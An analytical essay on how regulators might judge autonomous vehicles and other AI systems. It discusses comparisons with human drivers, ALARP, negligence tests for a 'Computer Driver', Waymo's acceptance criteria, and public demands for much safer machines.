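A rule that accepts cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers requires someone to show that they are. Kalra conceded that there was no accepted method for doing this before the cars were in wide use. Suppose a developer's estimate of a car's risk could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. A car estimated to be 10% safer than a human driver might then be 80% more dangerous, whereas one estimated to be 75% safer would still be at least 50% safer. A regulator who only wants cars to be no worse than human drivers therefore has a reason to ask for a much larger estimated improvement.

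Early harm may also set the technology back. Kalra acknowledged that a major backlash to a crash, even one caused by a relatively safe car, could halt the industry and lead to the greatest loss of life. She thought the right time to start was probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect".

We can use her figures to estimate how likely a backlash must be to justify waiting. Suppose a backlash would end driverless cars for good, and could happen only with early sales. Early sales would still save more lives on average unless the chance of a backlash were above 47%, since 53% of 1.1 million is about 580,000. But this assumes a 20-year wait. If a shorter wait would lead to 50,000 more deaths, a 5% chance of losing the technology would justify it.

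Cruise suspended its operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, but Waymo continued to expand. The backlash has so far fallen mainly on the company responsible, so a permanent end to the technology looks less likely than Kalra feared, though one company's crash could still turn a city against all self-driving cars.

### A cheap improvement left undone

ALARP, the British requirement to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, applies to each further precaution, however risky the person or technology the AI replaces. In its report for ONR, Adelard therefore asks an operator to show both that the AI's benefits outweigh the risks it introduces and that those risks are ALARP.

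A system can pass a comparison but fail ALARP, or the reverse. In an invented example, a hospital handles a million prescriptions a year, and its pharmacists let through 100 dangerous ones, which do an average of £10,000 of harm each.

| AI system | Dangerous prescriptions missed | Available improvement | No worse than the pharmacists? | ALARP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | An allergy check for £5,000 a year, which would catch 20 more | Yes | No |
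| B | 120 | Bringing back the pharmacists for £3 million a year, which would catch 20 more | No | Probably |

With system A, the hospital could prevent £200,000 of harm for £5,000, so it has to add the allergy check even though the AI already carries less risk than the pharmacists. With system B, preventing the same amount of harm would cost 15 times as much as the harm. ALARP might then allow a system riskier than its predecessor, although an inspector could well object to the hospital removing a precaution it already had.

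ALARP doesn't always require the safest possible component. Adelard thinks that for lower-hazard uses, an operator may be justified in adapting a pre-trained model from another company, even though the model may contain hidden faults. Building one from scratch could take more effort and data than the risk warrants.

Simon Burton applies the same reasoning to cars in his University of York post. He argues that a comparison with accident statistics may not be enough if existing standards and good engineering could make a car much safer than the average driver. His example is a car that is more likely than it should be to misidentify highway construction workers and hit them. Such crashes would hardly affect the accident total, because most of the highway has no construction workers on it, but he doubts that a court or the public would tolerate them.

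A supporter of the replacement argument can reply that ALARP justifies adding the allergy check, but not keeping the pharmacists until it is installed. If installation takes two months, waiting lets through about seven more dangerous prescriptions than starting with system A now. This seems right if the hospital does install the check. Once the AI is running and outperforms the pharmacists, people may feel little urgency to add it, so a regulator should set a deadline.

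Leaving out the automation may even make the system safer. Koopman and Widen's (2024) *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* describes a "risk subsidy", in which a conventional safety feature hides the harm done by a computer driver. Suppose ordinary cars have 100 crashes over some distance, while new cars with automatic emergency braking have 80 when people drive them and 90 when the computer does. The computer-driven cars have 10% fewer crashes than the ordinary cars, but 12.5% more than the same new cars driven by people. A replacement argument based on the average car would not reveal this harm. The paper cites an analysis in which early users of one automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than off, after adjustment.

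### A good average and a red light

Koopman and his co-author Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, agree that driverless cars should cause less harm overall than human drivers, but argue that this is not enough. They also want developers to avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people, follow industry safety standards, and deal with ethical problems, such as companies blaming a test driver for a dangerous test programme. Following standards matters especially early on, because it provides some evidence of safety before the cars have driven enough miles to measure their death rate.

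Their most distinctive objection concerns negligence. They imagine a driverless car that runs a red light and kills a pedestrian on a marked crossing while its passenger sleeps, as the manufacturer invited him to. A human driver who did this would probably be found negligent, and a good record would be no defence. They write that "someone who saves 1000 lives does not get a coupon for one free homicide", and they think halving road deaths should not excuse a driverless car either.

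The analogy has limits. A person who has saved 1,000 lives could still have stopped at the light, and society loses nothing by insisting on it. A developer may not yet know how to build a car that keeps all its safety advantages and never runs a red light. If a regulator bans the fleet until the developer learns how, more people die in the meantime, including some killed by human drivers who run red lights.

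Koopman and Widen's answer mostly concerns fixable patterns. They expect the public to react badly to crashes that a company could have prevented at reasonable cost, even if total harm has fallen. Their position is close to ALARP. It is persuasive when a company has deliberately programmed a car to break the rules, as with the Teslas recalled because their software rolled through stop signs. It is less persuasive for a rare mistake that nobody yet knows how to remove.

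Koopman and Widen also warn against excusing a self-driving car for a crash because someone else was more to blame. In one crash, a robotaxi turned left across the path of another car, expecting it to turn off the road as the lane markings required. When the car didn't turn, the robotaxi stopped in its path and the two collided. The other driver was speeding, but a defensive driver in the robotaxi's place would have waited a few seconds for the car to pass.

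### Judging each crash against a reasonable driver

Koopman and Widen, in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, propose that the law treat the driving software as a "Computer Driver". A court could find the software negligent whenever it took less care than an attentive, unimpaired human driver would have taken in similar circumstances, and the manufacturer would be responsible for the harm. The court would apply this test to one crash at a time, so nobody would need to know the crash rate of careful drivers.

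Making the manufacturer liable for crashes that a reasonable driver would have avoided would not necessarily keep a safer fleet off the road. Suppose human drivers in a city have 100 serious crashes a year, 60 of them through negligence. A driverless fleet that does the same driving has 20, of which 15 fail the reasonable-driver test. If each negligent crash costs $1 million in compensation, the manufacturer pays $15 million, while human drivers and their insurers would have paid $60 million. A larger share of the fleet's crashes are negligent (75% rather than 60%), but the company can still afford to operate, the victims receive compensation, and the company has a reason to prevent similar crashes.

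Used alone, however, the test could let through a fleet that crashes more often than people do. Koopman and Widen give the example of robotaxis that brake so unexpectedly that other cars hit them from behind twice as often as they hit human-driven cars. If courts blame the driver behind every time, the robotaxi company never pays. Koopman and Widen therefore want a company to show that its cars have fewer crashes than human drivers, both in total and counting only those where the company is at fault. Their proposal supplements the comparison of rates.

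A court would also have to decide what a reasonable driver would have done, which is hard when reaction times of a few tenths of a second matter. It could use Waymo's model of an attentive driver to help with this, but not to settle whether a reasonable driver would have slowed down earlier, which was the open question in the Santa Monica crash.

### Is beating human drivers part of "absence of unreasonable risk"?

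The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and an unreasonable risk as one "judged to be unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts" (quoted in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*). The definition does not mention human drivers, so people can disagree about where a comparison with them belongs.

*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that UN Regulation 157 and the European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 both use this idea of safety but take human driving as the baseline for acceptable risk. A favourable comparison with human drivers would then largely establish that a system is safe. One problem, according to the review, is that it remains unclear how developers should deal with anything beyond net accident statistics.

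Waymo treats the comparison as one part of a larger judgement. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out twelve criteria that the company uses before it approves new software. One compares predicted collision rates with a human benchmark, and another compares how the software responds to other people's mistakes with how a model driver would respond. Others cover cybersecurity, traffic rules, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and cars that stop where they shouldn't. Favarò and colleagues argue that a developer needs to both measure total harm and judge conduct in single events, rather than choose between them.

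Koopman and Widen list a lower total risk and the absence of unreasonable risk as separate requirements. They note that the American regulator, NHTSA, usually looks for a particular dangerous behaviour or defect, and that its decisions have not historically considered whether a vehicle reduces harm overall. The stop-sign recall and Waymo's recall over school buses both fit this pattern. Waymo's recall went ahead despite its cars' low rate of pedestrian injuries.

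Waymo and its critics both reject the total as a sufficient test. In practice, they disagree only about whether a good total can make up for a weakness elsewhere. If each requirement must be met separately, a car that keeps running red lights fails however few people it injures. Favarò and colleagues say that nobody can yet add all the risks into a single figure, and that reviewers should assess the criteria as a set. Waymo's reviewers presumably then have some freedom to decide how serious a weak result is, but an outsider can't tell how much because the paper gives no numerical targets.

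### Two criteria at once

*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) turns this into a structure for a safety case, with "global" and "scenario-based" acceptance criteria. A global criterion limits the harm from the whole system, and developers measure that harm statistically while the cars operate. Scenario-based criteria limit the risk in particular situations, and the developer must also give reasons to believe that unknown situations won't exceed those limits. For both kinds, the developer defines the criterion, shows that the system meets it, and keeps checking that it does.

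For a robotaxi fleet, the global criterion could be fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have, and a scenario-based one could be that a car passes a stopped school bus no more than once in 10,000 encounters. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* describes the scenario-based approach in more detail. The developer takes one hazardous behaviour, chooses a benchmark, derives a limit from that benchmark and turns the limit into tests with clear pass marks.

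Another option is to combine a fixed limit with ALARP. The hospital's AI would then have to miss no more than 100 dangerous prescriptions a year and also include every improvement that is worth its cost. Neither system in the table passes as it stands, but system A would pass after the hospital spent £5,000. Using both criteria helps because ALARP alone could allow system B, and the limit alone would give the hospital no reason to go below 100.

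One objection is that more criteria give a regulator more ways to reject a system that would save lives. Suppose a fleet prevents 100 injuries a year across a city but causes 2 more on streets near schools at drop-off time. A regulator who rejects the fleet for failing the school criterion gives up a net reduction of 98 injuries a year.

But the regulator could keep the cars off those streets at those times. The fleet would then prevent all 100 injuries without causing the extra 2. If a system is worse than its predecessor only in situations it can avoid, a strict scenario-based criterion can reduce harm overall. The criterion conflicts with reducing overall harm when the weakness can show up anywhere, as with a car that can't detect a person lying on the ground. Keeping the fleet off the road then results in 98 more injuries a year, which is hard to justify if the repair will take years,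 but easier if it will take a few weeks.

### How much safer people want machines to be

Surveys suggest that many people want far more than equal safety. Koopman and Widen report a study by Liu and colleagues, who found that people might tolerate driverless cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but that a car would have to be a hundred times as safe to be broadly acceptable.

Showing that a car met the higher figure would take a very long time. Koopman and Widen put the American death rate at about one per 74 million miles, so a car a hundred times as safe would have one death per 7.4 billion miles. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 22 billion miles without a death. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace the test would take 110 years. Showing that a car was five times as safe would take 1.1 billion miles without a death,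 or between five and six years.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) attribute such demands partly to distrust of algorithms and partly to people's belief that they drive better than average. Some of these people are right. If unimpaired drivers cover about 200 million miles between deaths, as Koopman roughly estimated, they are nearly three times as safe as the average. An unimpaired driver who switched to a car that only matched the average would then be taking on more risk. That could justify asking for a car three times as safe as the average, but it doesn't explain demands for one a hundred times as safe.

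These preferences are worth taking seriously. ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk in terms of what society finds unacceptable, so public opinion is relevant to whether a car counts as safe. People who refuse to use a safer car get no benefit from it, and people who feel that a company imposed it on them may support a ban. Christopher Morrison, an injury researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told Medical Xpress (2017) that RAND's statistical arguments made good sense, but that decisions would also depend on how far people tolerate machine errors compared with human errors.

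Still, a number from a survey is a poor basis for a legal minimum. People can answer "a hundred times" without facing any consequences, and they have no reason to think about the deaths that would occur while waiting for cars that safe if the question doesn't mention them. Waymo's cars have about a sixth as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers, so judged on injuries, they would meet a standard of five times as safe but fail a standard of a hundred times. A city that enforced the higher standard would go back to human drivers and have more injury crashes as a result.

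Passengers who want a hundredfold improvement in safety don't need a law to refuse to ride. Pedestrians can't opt out, so their views should carry more weight in deciding whether to allow the cars. But they can't opt out of human drivers either. A regulator who wants pedestrians' views should ask them to choose between actual options, such as cars five times as safe next year or a hundred times as safe in 2045, and tell them how many pedestrians would be expected to die by 2045 under each.
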